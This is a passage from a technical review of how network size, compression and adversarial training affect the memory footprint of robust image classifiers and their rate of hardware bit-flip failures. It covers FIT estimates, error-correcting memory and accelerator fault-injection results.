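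Wide networks also take longer to train. One run took 12 GPU-hours at width 1, 20 at width 5 and 32 at width 10, so testing six values of λ at width 10 took 192 GPU-hours. To shorten this search, a new method tunes λ on a very narrow network and then adjusts it automatically while the wide one trains. This took 50 GPU-hours in total and reached the same robust accuracy as the full search.

### Size, data and computation

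A larger network gains less if it does not also have more data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters against ten-step PGD. The training sets contained 5 to 100 million CIFAR-10-style images, which they produced with generative models. They found that the loss closely followed this formula:

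loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. B and E depend on the quality of the generated images, while A, α and β are constants fitted to the training runs.

A training run took about 7,822 × N × D floating-point operations, whereas the usual rule for language models is 6 × N × D. The constant is larger because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in an image, and because every image needs ten attack steps. The best network size grew roughly as computation to the power 0.48, and the best number of images as computation to the power 0.52. With a hundred times as much computation, the best network would therefore be about nine times as large and trained on about eleven times as many images.

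By this standard, the previous record holder was too large. This WideResNet-70-16 (70 layers, width 16) had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.7% against AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training computation to train a WideResNet-82-8 on more images. It reached 71.6% with 79 million parameters, less than a third as many.

Their best result, 73.7%, came from a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million images. The sizes of the shallower networks in the family imply that it has about 365 million parameters, and the formula gives about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations for its training. It scored about two points higher than the WideResNet-82-8, with 4.6 times as many parameters. It had fewer parameters than training images (p < n), so the universal law would rule out a smooth fit below the noise level, yet it set the record for robust accuracy. This is another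 sign that the law's minimum does not apply directly to practical networks.

Designers can also choose a smaller network. The fitted formula implies that a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation, by training on more images. This will often be worthwhile, because training happens once, while the deployed network takes up memory for as long as it is in use.

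Bartoldson and colleagues do not expect scale alone to solve the problem. Their formula levels off at about 90% robust accuracy, and reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations. Part of the remaining error comes from the attacks. After three team members and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered images that the best network got wrong, the team judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. The study covers only WideResNets and CIFAR-10, so other architectures and datasets may scale differently.

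### Leading robust networks and the memory they need

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that measures the accuracy of robust models under AutoAttack. Its most robust CIFAR-10 model reaches 75.3%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). That model is a WideResNet-94-16, the same architecture as in Bartoldson and colleagues' best result, with a modification called MeanSparse. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists parameter counts and AutoAttack accuracy for robust ImageNet models from several families.

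The table combines these figures with Pan and Yao's result for a ResNet-18 trained with PGD and averaged weights. Memory is the number of parameters times four bytes at 32 bits or one byte at 8 bits. The accuracies were reported for the original networks, without conversion to 8 bits. The attacks had a budget of 8 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Weights at 32 bits | Weights at 8 bits | Robust accuracy |
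|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ordinary training | 11 million | 45 MB | 11 MB | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adversarial training | 11 million | 45 MB | 11 MB | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 316 MB | 79 MB | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 1,068 MB | 267 MB | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 million | 1,460 MB | 365 MB | 73.7% |
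| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | about 365 million | 1,460 MB | 365 MB | 75.3% |
| ImageNet | ViT-S-ConvStem | 22.8 million | 91 MB | 23 MB | 49.5% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 178 MB | 45 MB | 42.2% |
| ImageNet | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.9 million | 276 MB | 69 MB | 42.4% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 791 MB | 198 MB | 60.1% |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 196.5 million | 786 MB | 197 MB | 62.3% |

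On CIFAR-10, the leading robust model needs about 33 times as much memory for weights as a ResNet-18. Such a large network is much less useful in ordinary training. In the baselines that Bunzel collected, an ordinary ResNet-18 has a clean accuracy of 93.0%, and a WideResNet-28-10, with about 37 million parameters, already reaches 96.0%. This difference between ordinary and robust training is the best argument that robustness requires extra size. However, part of the gap between the robust networks comes from training data, because the WideResNets at the top trained on huge sets of generated images, while Pan and Yao's ResNet-18 trained on the ordinary dataset.

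On ImageNet, architecture and training can matter more than the number of parameters. The ViT-S-ConvStem, a small vision transformer with convolutional first layers, has robust accuracy seven points higher than a WideResNet-50-2 three times its size. The two most robust models are also the two largest, but they have the usual number of parameters for their architectures, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. An engineer already using one of these architectures would not need a larger network to match their robust accuracy, though adversarial training would lower clean accuracy.

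A larger network can be worse. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), adversarially trained versions of a ResNet-50 (23.5 million parameters) beat those of a WideResNet-50-2 (66.9 million) on both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the most robust pair, robust accuracy was 45.6% for the smaller network and 38.5% for the larger. The wide network also did worse after ordinary training, with 83.3% clean accuracy against 90.0%, so the training recipe probably didn't suit it.

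During inference, a network also needs memory for activations, but they take up little of the total when it processes one image at a time. The largest layer outputs in a WideResNet-70-16 have 256 channels of 32 × 32 values, which take about 1 MB at 32 bits, compared with 1,068 MB for the weights. The chip can discard most of these outputs after the next few layers have used them. With a batch of 128 images, each such output takes 134 MB, so activations take up a larger share of memory on a server that processes batches than in a camera that handles single frames. The number of hardware faults to expect in a given amount of memory depends on the type of memory and how long the network runs.

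### Added parts

Widening a network adds weights to nearly every layer. Some defences instead add new parts to the network, which may increase the number of weights by a fraction of a percent or double it.

A second set of normalization layers adds very little to a model's size. These layers rescale each channel's activations, and some training methods keep one set for clean images and another for altered ones. Each set stores four numbers per channel. A ResNet-18 has 4,800 normalized channels, so a second set adds 19,200 numbers to about 11 million, or less than 0.2%. If the deployed network uses only one of the sets, it doesn't need to store the other.

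Denoising blocks add parameters to a model. They smooth a layer's activations to suppress the disturbance that an altered image causes, then usually mix the channels with a 1×1 convolution. For 512 channels, that convolution has 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights, about 2% of a ResNet-18. The smoothing may also need extra computation, which the parameter count doesn't include.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a single module late in the network, after the fourth block of a ResNet-18 or the third block of a WideResNet-34-10. Under the hardest attack it reports for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 49.3%, compared with 48.7% for FPCM, an earlier plug-in defence. Wu and colleagues obtained a similar gain by increasing the width from 5 to 10 with a tuned λ.

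Ensembles need the most memory and computation, because every member has to be loaded and run on each image. MixedNUTS, for example, combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. According to Bunzel, its clean accuracy is 4.3 points below that of the best ordinary model, the smallest gap of any robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard. The weights of both networks are held in memory, so counting only those of the robust one would understate how many bits a fault could hit.

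### Compressing robust networks

*Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* (2019) gives some support to the view that adversarially trained networks need all their weights, in which case removing some should quickly destroy their robustness. It found that smaller adversarially trained networks had lower clean and robust accuracy, and that adversarial training left fewer weights at zero than ordinary training did, so there was less to remove. It estimates that a network may have to be four times as large for strong robustness on MNIST as for top clean accuracy. Pruning a network before adversarial training also worked poorly. The paper proposes pruning during adversarial training instead, so that the remaining weights can adapt to attacks as others are removed.

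Dangarikar and Merkel pruned a small MNIST network by setting its smallest weights to zero and then retraining it, and found that it lost very little accuracy. Without hardware faults, its robust accuracy against PGD was 91.2% with no pruning, 92.3% with 60% of the weights removed and 89.6% with 80% removed. Results varied by about one point between runs, so only the drop at 80% might be a real loss. Clean accuracy stayed at 98.3–98.4%. When they added faults, pruning had no consistent effect. MNIST is an easy dataset, however, and a network with many spare weights when classifying digits might have few when classifying photographs.

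Pruning has also produced competitive networks on CIFAR-10. In a comparison by Wu and colleagues, *HYDRA* (2020), a method for pruning adversarially robust networks, reached 57.1% accuracy against AutoAttack with a WideResNet-28-10. RST, a training method without pruning, reached 59.5% with the same architecture. Both used extra unlabelled images. The comparison does not include the share of weights removed, so it does not show how much memory HYDRA saved.

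Experiments have given conflicting results on whether pruning helps or harms robustness. *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes earlier work in which moderate pruning made networks more robust, but leaving less than about 5% of the weights made them less robust. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner also found contradictory results when they reviewed the field in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023). Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that the results differ because of what researchers prune (single weights or whole filters), when they prune, how they choose what to remove, and whether training is ordinary or adversarial. Some of the positive results come from ordinarily trained networks, where pruning may act as a mild regularizer, and these provide little evidence about how many weights an adversarially trained network can lose.

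Setting weights to zero does not save memory, since a zero takes up as much space as any other number. Saving memory requires storing only the remaining weights and their positions. One simple scheme uses one extra bit per original position. With 80% of the weights removed, a million 32-bit weights then need 7.4 million bits instead of 32 million, a saving of 77%. At 8 bits per weight, they need 2.6 million instead of 8 million, a saving of 68%. Removing entire filters avoids recording each weight's position and suits ordinary hardware better, but gives less freedom in choosing which weights to keep.

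Quantization to 8 bits cuts the memory for weights to a quarter however the network was trained, but adversarially trained networks may lose more precision. Rounding shifts a value by up to half a scaling factor. The largest difference in scaling factors that Fasfous and colleagues measured was about sevenfold, which would raise the maximum rounding error from 0.005 (at v = 0.01) to 0.035 (at v = 0.07). Like bit flips, rounding does the most harm where a few extreme values stretch a layer's range.

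## Does a larger memory footprint mean more failures?

A network with more weights in unprotected memory will usually fail more often. Each fault tends to do somewhat less damage in a larger network, but in most published comparisons the damage per fault falls far more slowly than the size grows. Error-correcting memory can remove most of the difference in failure rate. The rate also depends heavily on where the chip keeps the weights and for how long.

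### The standard estimate

Reliability engineers multiply three numbers for each memory on a chip, then add up the results:

failure rate (FIT) = raw upset rate per megabit × megabits × probability that an upset changes the output

An upset is a particle strike that flips a bit. The first two numbers give the exposure and the third is the sensitivity.

In 2017, Li and colleagues applied this formula to Eyeriss, an accelerator with a published design, which they scaled to a 16-nanometre process. They used a raw rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit, extrapolated from measurements on 28-nanometre memory. The chip's main buffer holds 784 kilobytes, or 6.125 megabits, so it should have about 125.5 upsets per billion hours. With ConvNet, a five-layer network for CIFAR-10, 69.7% of flips in this buffer changed the top answer. This gives 87.5 FIT, far above the 10 FIT they cite as the limit for an entire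 chip in a car. With AlexNet, a larger network for ImageNet, only 0.16% of flips in the buffer changed the top answer, which gives 0.2 FIT.

The chip maker AMD gives more recent raw rates, adjusted to conditions in New York City, under *SEU and Soft Error Rate Measurements* in its *Device Reliability Report* (2025). On its 7-nanometre chips, one type of on-chip memory, block RAM, has 15 FIT per megabit and another, UltraRAM, has 2, both uncertain by 50%. Block RAM from the 65-nanometre generation had 692, so each megabit has become much less prone to errors. But Narasimham, Montoya and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Trends and Bias Dependence of SRAM SER* that the rate per bit rose between the 7- and 5-nanometre generations before falling between 5 and 3. At 3 nanometres, it also depended strongly on the supply voltage.

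Engineers can also derive a raw rate from a test in a neutron beam, where upsets come much faster. Nvidia divides the number of upsets by the memory size and by the number of neutrons per square centimetre, then multiplies by the natural flux in New York, about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour. In AMD's beam tests, its 7-nanometre block RAM had an effective target area of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ square centimetres per bit. At that flux, a million such bits would have 15.6 upsets in a billion hours, close to the measured 15. For UltraRAM, the same calculation gives 3.9, about twice the measured value.

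### A worked example

The table applies the formula to 8-bit weights at 15 FIT per megabit (one million bits). ResNet-20 and ResNet-56 are small CIFAR-10 networks, and the two WideResNets are the robust networks from the scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues. The failure rates assume that each upset has a 1% probability of changing the output, a round number chosen for illustration. The last column gives the probability at which each network would fail as often as ResNet-20.

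| Network | Parameters | Megabits | Upsets per billion hours | Failure rate at 1% | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 2.16 | 32 | 0.32 FIT | 1% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.85 million | 6.8 | 102 | 1.02 FIT | 0.32% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 632 | 9,480 | 95 FIT | 0.0034% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 million | 2,920 | 43,800 | 438 FIT | 0.00074% |

A million devices running one of these networks around the clock for a year would have an estimated 3 failures with ResNet-20 and 3,800 with WideResNet-94-16.

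Under the formula, if a network becomes s times as large and the raw rate stays the same, an upset must be 1/s as likely to cause damage for the failure rate to stay the same. ResNet-56 is about 3.1 times as large as ResNet-20, so an upset would have to be about a third as likely to change its output. For WideResNet-94-16, the probability would have to be about 1,350 times lower than for ResNet-20.

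The type of memory can matter more than a moderate difference in size. Moving ResNet-56 from block RAM to UltraRAM would cut its estimated rate to 0.14 FIT, less than half that of ResNet-20 in block RAM.

### Error-correcting memory

The estimate above assumes that nothing repairs the flipped bits. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with the data and uses them to find and correct errors. *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (Guan, Ning and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual version, which adds 8 check bits to each 64-bit block of data so that it can correct any single flip in the block and detect any two. The WideResNet-94-16 would need about 46 MB of check bits for its 365 MB of weights.

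ECC almost eliminates failures from separate upsets. If the system checks and corrects every word once a day, then at 15 FIT per megabit, two separate upsets would hit the same word of the WideResNet-94-16 between checks only about once in 10¹⁵ hours. The greater risk is a single particle that flips several neighbouring bits, which is why Nvidia counts upset events and flipped bits separately. Chip designers often space out the bits of a word so that one strike rarely hits two of them. To bring the WideResNet-94-16 down to the failure rate of an unprotected ResNet-20, ECC and such measures would have to stop about 99.93% of the upsets that would otherwise cause failures.

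ECC can work without extra memory. Guan and colleagues found that more than 99% of the 8-bit weights in ordinary image classifiers lie between −64 and 63 and so need only seven bits. They retrained networks so that weights outside that range appeared only in every eighth position, then stored the check bits in the unused bits of the seven weights in between. The networks kept their 8-bit accuracy and were protected about as well as with ordinary ECC.

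Many chips have ECC only in some places. Li and colleagues warn that it can add a lot of overhead to the small buffers beside each arithmetic unit, because the chip reads them in small pieces and each piece needs its own check bits. *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, by Chen, Tan and colleagues, notes that cheap or outdated hardware often has no error correction. Studies of language models on data-centre hardware tend to assume that ECC protects the memory. For instance, *ReaLM*, a 2025 method for protecting language models, leaves memory faults to ECC and studies only errors in computation.

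### Where the weights are and how long the chip works

Li and colleagues' formula counts the bits in the hardware, which may differ from the number in the network. The Eyeriss buffer holds 784 KB whether the chip runs ConvNet or AlexNet. A network with 365 MB of weights would not fit, so the chip would keep them in main memory and load them in portions. Its on-chip exposure per hour would be no higher than for a smaller network that also filled the buffer and kept the chip equally busy. Main memory has its own upset rate, which Li and colleagues left out.

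A disadvantage of keeping a small network on the chip is that a flipped weight stays wrong until the chip reloads it. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* (2021) therefore multiplies the standard formula by N, the expected number of runs before the chip reloads the data. Suppose ResNet-20 stays on the chip for 10,000 images at a time and each flipped weight changes 1% of predictions. Each upset then causes about 100 wrong predictions, and all upsets together cause about 3,200 per billion hours. A large network that streams through a 784-kilobyte buffer and reloads it for every image has N = 1. If each flipped weight again changes 1% of predictions and main memory is well protected, upsets in the buffer would cause about one wrong prediction per billion hours. Regularly reloading the small network from a protected copy would remove most of its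 disadvantage.

Activations are less of a concern for image classifiers. Guan and colleagues protected only weights because activations exist for milliseconds and earlier work had found them much less sensitive to faults. Activation memory also grows in proportion to a network's width, whereas weight memory grows with roughly the square of the width. Language models, however, keep some activations for the whole conversation. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) describes how a model stores these in a key-value cache and reads them again for every new token, so a bit flip there can affect the rest of an answer.

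Larger networks also keep the arithmetic units busy for longer. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) gives the probability that a flip-flop, a one-bit store in the chip's logic, flips during one clock cycle:

probability per cycle = FIT per megabyte / (2²⁰ × 8 × 10⁹ × 3600 × clock frequency)

The denominator converts megabytes to bits and a billion hours to clock cycles. If a network needs ten times as many cycles per image, a flip-flop is about ten times as likely to flip while the chip processes that image. At a fixed frame rate, harmful logic faults per hour also rise, because the chip spends less time idle, and flips during idle time are often harmless. ECC on the weights does not protect against these faults.

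### Faults that disappear

Many upsets never reach the output. Li and colleagues found that about 84% of faults in AlexNet disappeared during either ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, or pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area. Normalization layers also shrank large errors by averaging them with correct values nearby. On AMD's programmable chips, only about 5% of upsets in the memory that configures the circuits cause a malfunction, mainly because a typical design leaves most connections unused.

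The number format can matter more than the number of bits. Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit formats on AlexNet, one with 5 bits for the whole-number part and one with 21. The failure rate of the arithmetic units was 0.002 FIT with the 5-bit version and 0.42 FIT with the 21-bit version. Both formats use the same amount of memory, but a flipped bit can produce a far larger number in the second. Guan and colleagues found that 8-bit networks were more resilient than networks in the other formats they tried. Converting a 32-bit network to 8 bits therefore reduces exposure to a quarter and often lowers sensitivity.

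### Do larger networks withstand each fault better?

In a 2025 retrospective, Li and colleagues collected figures for the probability that one fault changes an image classifier's answer, which allow a rough test of the break-even rule. The table combines three of these figures, all from the same study of 8-bit ImageNet networks, with parameter counts from Guan and colleagues. The last column multiplies size by probability, scaled so that SqueezeNet is 1.

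| Network | Parameters | Probability of a changed answer | Relative failure estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 1.2 million | 0.35% | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.5 million | 0.25% | 15 |
| AlexNet | 61.1 million | 0.8% | 116 |

ResNet-50 is 21 times as large as SqueezeNet, but a fault was about 70% as likely to change its answer as SqueezeNet's. AlexNet was larger, and a fault was more likely to change its answer. VGG19 had the lowest probability in that study, 0.15%, but it has more than 100 times as many parameters as SqueezeNet, so it would still fail far more often. This test is inexact because the study injected faults into the outputs of units, and faults in weights may behave differently.

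In the Eyeriss results, however, the smaller network was more sensitive. A flip in the main buffer was about 436 times as likely to change ConvNet's answer as AlexNet's, so AlexNet would have to be about 436 times as large to fail as often. Size is probably not the main reason for this difference. Li and colleagues attribute ConvNet's sensitivity to its few layers and lack of normalization. Its activations were also small, mostly within ±12, but flipping the highest whole-number bit in the 16-bit format changes a value by 16.

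Comparisons within one family of models avoid some of these differences. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, injected bit flips into the instructions of an A100 GPU while it ran a smaller and a larger model from each of three language-model families. In every family, a fault was less likely to cause a visible failure in the larger model. However, visible failures include crashes as well as wrong outputs, and crashes were more common for most bit positions. Crashes often come from a corrupted memory address, which spare weights cannot correct.

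Chai and colleagues also measured how often an error in one component, such as an attention layer, led to a wrong output. The table compares the change in this rate from the smaller to the larger model with the reduction needed to offset the larger model's size.

| Family | Sizes | Growth | Change in vulnerability | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 124 million to 774 million | 6.2 times | −44% | −84% |
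| Qwen3 | 0.59 billion to 1.72 billion | 2.9 times | −46% | −66% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.23 billion to 3.21 billion | 2.6 times | +15% | −62% |

In none of the model families was the larger model resilient enough per error to offset its size, and the larger Llama model was more vulnerable per error. The results by layer are even worse for the larger models. GPT2-large had a markedly higher error rate across its layers than GPT2, and the first layer of the larger Llama model reached an error rate of nearly 30%. These experiments corrupted computation, so they are only indirect evidence about bit flips in stored weights.

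Some studies favour larger models by giving every model the same number of bit flips. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025), 5,000 flips reduced the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 4.8%, while one with 70 billion kept 58.4%. The larger model has about 47 times as many parameters, so the same rate of flips per parameter would give the smaller model about 107 flips. The result is good evidence that one flip does less damage in the larger model, but it does not show that the larger model would fail less often in the field. The experiments also treat the flips as an attack, so they may not represent random faults.

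A single memory fault can harm even a model with billions of parameters. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) ran over 13 million fault injections for *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, mostly on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They assumed that ECC would correct single-bit flips in memory, so they simulated each memory fault by flipping two bits of one weight. Across all tasks and fault types, performance fell by 2.28% on average and by 13.09% in the worst case. Memory faults did more harm than computation faults.

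They also compared a dense model of about 3 billion parameters with a mixture-of-experts model of 18.4 billion, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The larger model was more vulnerable on multiple-choice questions, because a fault could send a token to the wrong expert. It was more reliable when writing longer answers, because later tokens often bypassed the faulty expert.

Averages can also hide rare collapses. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped random bits at a rate of 3 in 10,000 in OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights. Most of the 500 trials stayed close to normal, but in 26 the model's text predictions became drastically worse. In representative cases, one of the flips alone reproduced the collapse. At 15 FIT per megabit, particles would take about 2.3 million years to cause that many flips, so the rate is more relevant to worn-out memory or memory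 run at too low a voltage. However, a particle could hit a single critical bit at any time.

### When redundancy outweighs exposure

The break-even rule is easier to understand by counting critical bits, those whose flip changes the output. If bits flip one at a time, the failure rate is the raw flip rate per bit multiplied by the number of critical bits. Adding harmless bits lowers the average damage per flip but leaves the failure rate unchanged. Extra weights reduce failures only if they add fewer critical bits than they make harmless.

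For example, suppose that a network averages several identical copies of an 8-bit weight with a scaling factor of 0.01, and that its answer changes if the average moves by more than 0.2. With one copy, flipping bit 5, 6 or 7 moves the value by 0.32, 0.64 or 1.28, so three bits are critical. More copies reduce the effect of each flip but also add bits:

| Copies | Total bits | Critical bits | Probability that a flip changes the answer |
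|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| 4 | 32 | 4 | 12.5% |
| 8 | 64 | 0 | 0% |

Two or four copies make each flip less harmful but increase the failure rate by a third. With eight copies, even the largest flip moves the average by only 0.16, and no single flip changes the answer. In a real network the margin differs between images, so the failure rate would change more gradually as copies are added.

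Redundancy can be much more efficient when designers add it specifically to tolerate faults. Triple modular redundancy runs three copies and takes a majority vote. This triples the exposure, but a fault in one copy cannot change the result if the other two agree. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes versions with less overhead, such as a vote among several small networks, or copies of only the most sensitive units. Full duplication is impractical for large language models, according to *LM-Fix* (2025), which instead detects flipped weights, adding about 1% to 8% to running time.

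A robust network's extra weights may provide less redundancy than such copies do, since the network may need many of them to fit the attacks. However, Dangarikar and Merkel's pruning results suggest that some robust networks have more weights than they need. The size comparisons above used ordinary models, so they don't show how much redundancy remains after adversarial training.

### Deliberate bit flips

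All these estimates are for random faults. Bit flips chosen by an attacker do far more harm than the same number of random ones, and their frequency depends on the attacker's access to the system rather than on the raw upset rate. A low FIT estimate is therefore not evidence that a network is secure against deliberate bit flips, and that security has to be assessed separately.

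## What happened when bit flips were injected into adversarially trained networks on an accelerator?

When Fasfous and colleagues injected bit flips into a working accelerator, adversarially trained networks changed their predictions 62% to 95% more often than ordinary ones. The two versions of each network were the same size, so size cannot explain the difference. The researchers attributed it to larger scaling factors in the adversarially trained networks. Stronger weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small, narrowed the gap. However, the flips were far more frequent than in normal use, and the experiment does not rule out other explanations for the difference.

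### How the experiment worked

The team used a 64-multiplier version of NVDLA, an accelerator design published by Nvidia. They loaded it onto a board with a reprogrammable chip and added a small circuit that could flip a chosen bit in a number just before a multiplier used it. Injecting the faults in real hardware avoided slow simulations of the chip's circuits.

They trained ResNet-20 and ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, once in the ordinary way and once with the single-step adversarial training of Wong and colleagues. They then converted every network to 8-bit integers, using the same images for calibration. The benchmark varied four things:

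- **Rate:** one flip in every 10, 50, 100, 200 or 500 operations of an affected multiplier.
- **Data type:** activations or weights.
- **Bit position:** bit 5, 6 or 7. Bit 7 determines the sign, so flipping it turns a stored 50 into −78.
- **Share of multipliers:** 25%, 50% or 100%.

This gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 90 fault settings. The accelerator classified all 10,000 test images under each, for a total of 900,000 classifications per network. Any changed prediction counted as a failure.

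Fasfous and colleagues injected bit flips at regular intervals rather than choosing the most damaging ones, because they wanted results that would help hardware designers and considered targeted attacks a poor guide to accidental faults. They cite an attack that destroyed a network with 13 chosen flips among 93 million bits, and put the probability of those flips happening by chance at about 10⁻⁹⁵.

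### Failure rates

The table gives the mean failure rate over all 90 settings, then separately for activation and weight faults. Robust accuracy is the accuracy against 20-step PGD with no hardware faults.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | All faults | Activation faults | Weight faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, ordinary | 92.0% | 1.0% | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
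| ResNet-20, adversarial | 81.6% | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| ResNet-20, adversarial, strong weight decay | 77.7% | 70.4% | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-20, ordinary, 60% pruned | 89.6% | 1.2% | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| ResNet-20, ordinary, no batch normalization | 79.1% | 5.0% | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| ResNet-56, ordinary | 92.9% | 4.5% | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-56, adversarial | 82.7% | 72.7% | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
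| ResNet-56, adversarial, strong weight decay | 83.4% | 74.7% | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-56, ordinary, 50% pruned | 92.0% | 2.7% | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

The robust accuracies look high for such small networks because the attack had a perturbation budget of only 2. They are not comparable to most of the CIFAR-10 results above, which used a budget of 8.

Adversarial training raised the failure rate for both activation faults and weight faults. With ResNet-20, activation faults caused 64% more failures and weight faults 58% more. With ResNet-56, the increases were 100% and 76%. The increases for weight faults were also large, although Fasfous and colleagues emphasize the activation faults.

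The averages hide a larger relative difference under milder faults:

| Fault settings | ResNet-20, ordinary | ResNet-20, adversarial | ResNet-56, ordinary | ResNet-56, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 5 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Bit 7 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| One flip in 200 operations | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| One flip in 10 operations | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 25% of multipliers | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
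| 100% of multipliers | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.54 |

The adversarially trained networks failed 3 to 3.5 times as often as the ordinary ones when bit 5 was flipped, but only 1.3 to 1.5 times as often when the sign bit was flipped. The second ratio is smaller partly because failure rates have a ceiling. If faults are so severe that a ten-class network's predictions no longer depend on the image, about 90% of those predictions will differ from the originals, however the network was trained. Averaging harsh settings with mild ones therefore makes the two kinds of training look more alike.

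In almost all cases, flipping the sign bit in a quarter of the multipliers caused more failures than flipping bit 6 in all of them. Fasfous and colleagues suggest that designers could save chip area by protecting only the sign-bit calculations, perhaps in only some of the multipliers.

### Activation faults and weight faults

Activation flips caused more failures than weight flips in every network. Each flip in this benchmark corrupted one input to one multiplication. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Guan and colleagues' decision to protect only weights, because they were concerned with flips in memory, which affect every multiplication that uses the weight.

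The remaining difference is probably because many activations are zero, since ReLU sets negative values to zero. The error from a flipped weight is multiplied by an activation, so it disappears when that activation is zero. The error from a flipped activation is multiplied by weights, and few weights in an unpruned network are exactly zero, so it rarely disappears this way.

### Depth and pruning

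ResNet-56 failed less often than ResNet-20 under both kinds of training. At the same flip rate, it receives about three times as many flips because it needs about 125 million multiplications per image, compared with about 41 million for ResNet-20. Unlike in most of the size comparisons above, the larger network's tolerance outweighed its extra exposure. Fasfous and colleagues attribute this tolerance partly to batch normalization, which rescales each channel's activations after every convolution and keeps early errors from growing with depth.

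By the same reasoning, the pruned networks look less resilient than the averages suggest. Pruning removed 60% of ResNet-20's operations and half of ResNet-56's, so the pruned versions received correspondingly fewer flips per image. But the failure rate fell only from 0.29 to 0.27 for ResNet-20 and rose from 0.22 to 0.28 for ResNet-56, so each flip must have done more harm on average. Failures rose sharply when faults affected every multiplier. The team pruned only ordinary networks, so these results do not show how pruning affects the fault tolerance of adversarially trained ones.

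### The scaling-factor explanation

Fasfous and colleagues propose that adversarial training increases the amount by which each bit flip changes a value. Altered images contain pixel values outside the distribution of the training data. To classify them correctly, the network learns a wider range of weights and batch-normalization parameters. Calibration then sets larger scaling factors to cover the wider range of values, even though it uses only clean images. The scaling factors were up to about seven times those of the same layers in the ordinary networks, and the change caused by a flip grows in proportion.

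The ResNet-20 without batch normalization gives this explanation some support. Its scaling factors grew in the deeper layers, where one was 211 times as large as in the normal network, and its failure rate was about twice as high (0.60 against 0.29). The team concludes that fault studies of older networks such as AlexNet, which lack batch normalization after every convolution, exaggerate the problem for modern ones. But removing batch normalization also removes the rescaling that limits errors while the network runs, and in this case it lowered clean accuracy by 13 points, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the larger scaling factors.

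Larger scaling factors do the most harm when a few extreme values stretch a layer's range. If all the values grow together, the errors stay the same size relative to them. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, note that the same is true of rescaling a network's weights, which usually leaves its decisions unchanged. Batch normalization can even cancel the growth. If all the activations entering a convolution become seven times larger, so does its output, but batch normalization then divides that output by a standard deviation seven times larger, so the error is no larger than before.

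Fasfous and colleagues report only the scaling factors, not the typical size of the values in each layer. Without both, we can't tell whether all the values grew or only the extremes did. They describe the distributions as stretched, which could mean either.

Stutz and colleagues also found that limiting the size of weights during training made networks more tolerant of bit errors, even though the mean relative error in the weights increased. They attribute this to the networks relying on more of their weights. How much a bit flip changes a weight therefore doesn't fully predict the damage it will do.

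### The test with stronger weight decay

To shrink the scaling factors, Fasfous and colleagues trained the adversarial networks again with much stronger weight decay. The training loss was:

total loss = classification loss + α × penalty for large weights

Raising α from 0.0004 to 0.05, a factor of 125, brought the scaling factors of the convolutional layers back to about their level under ordinary training.

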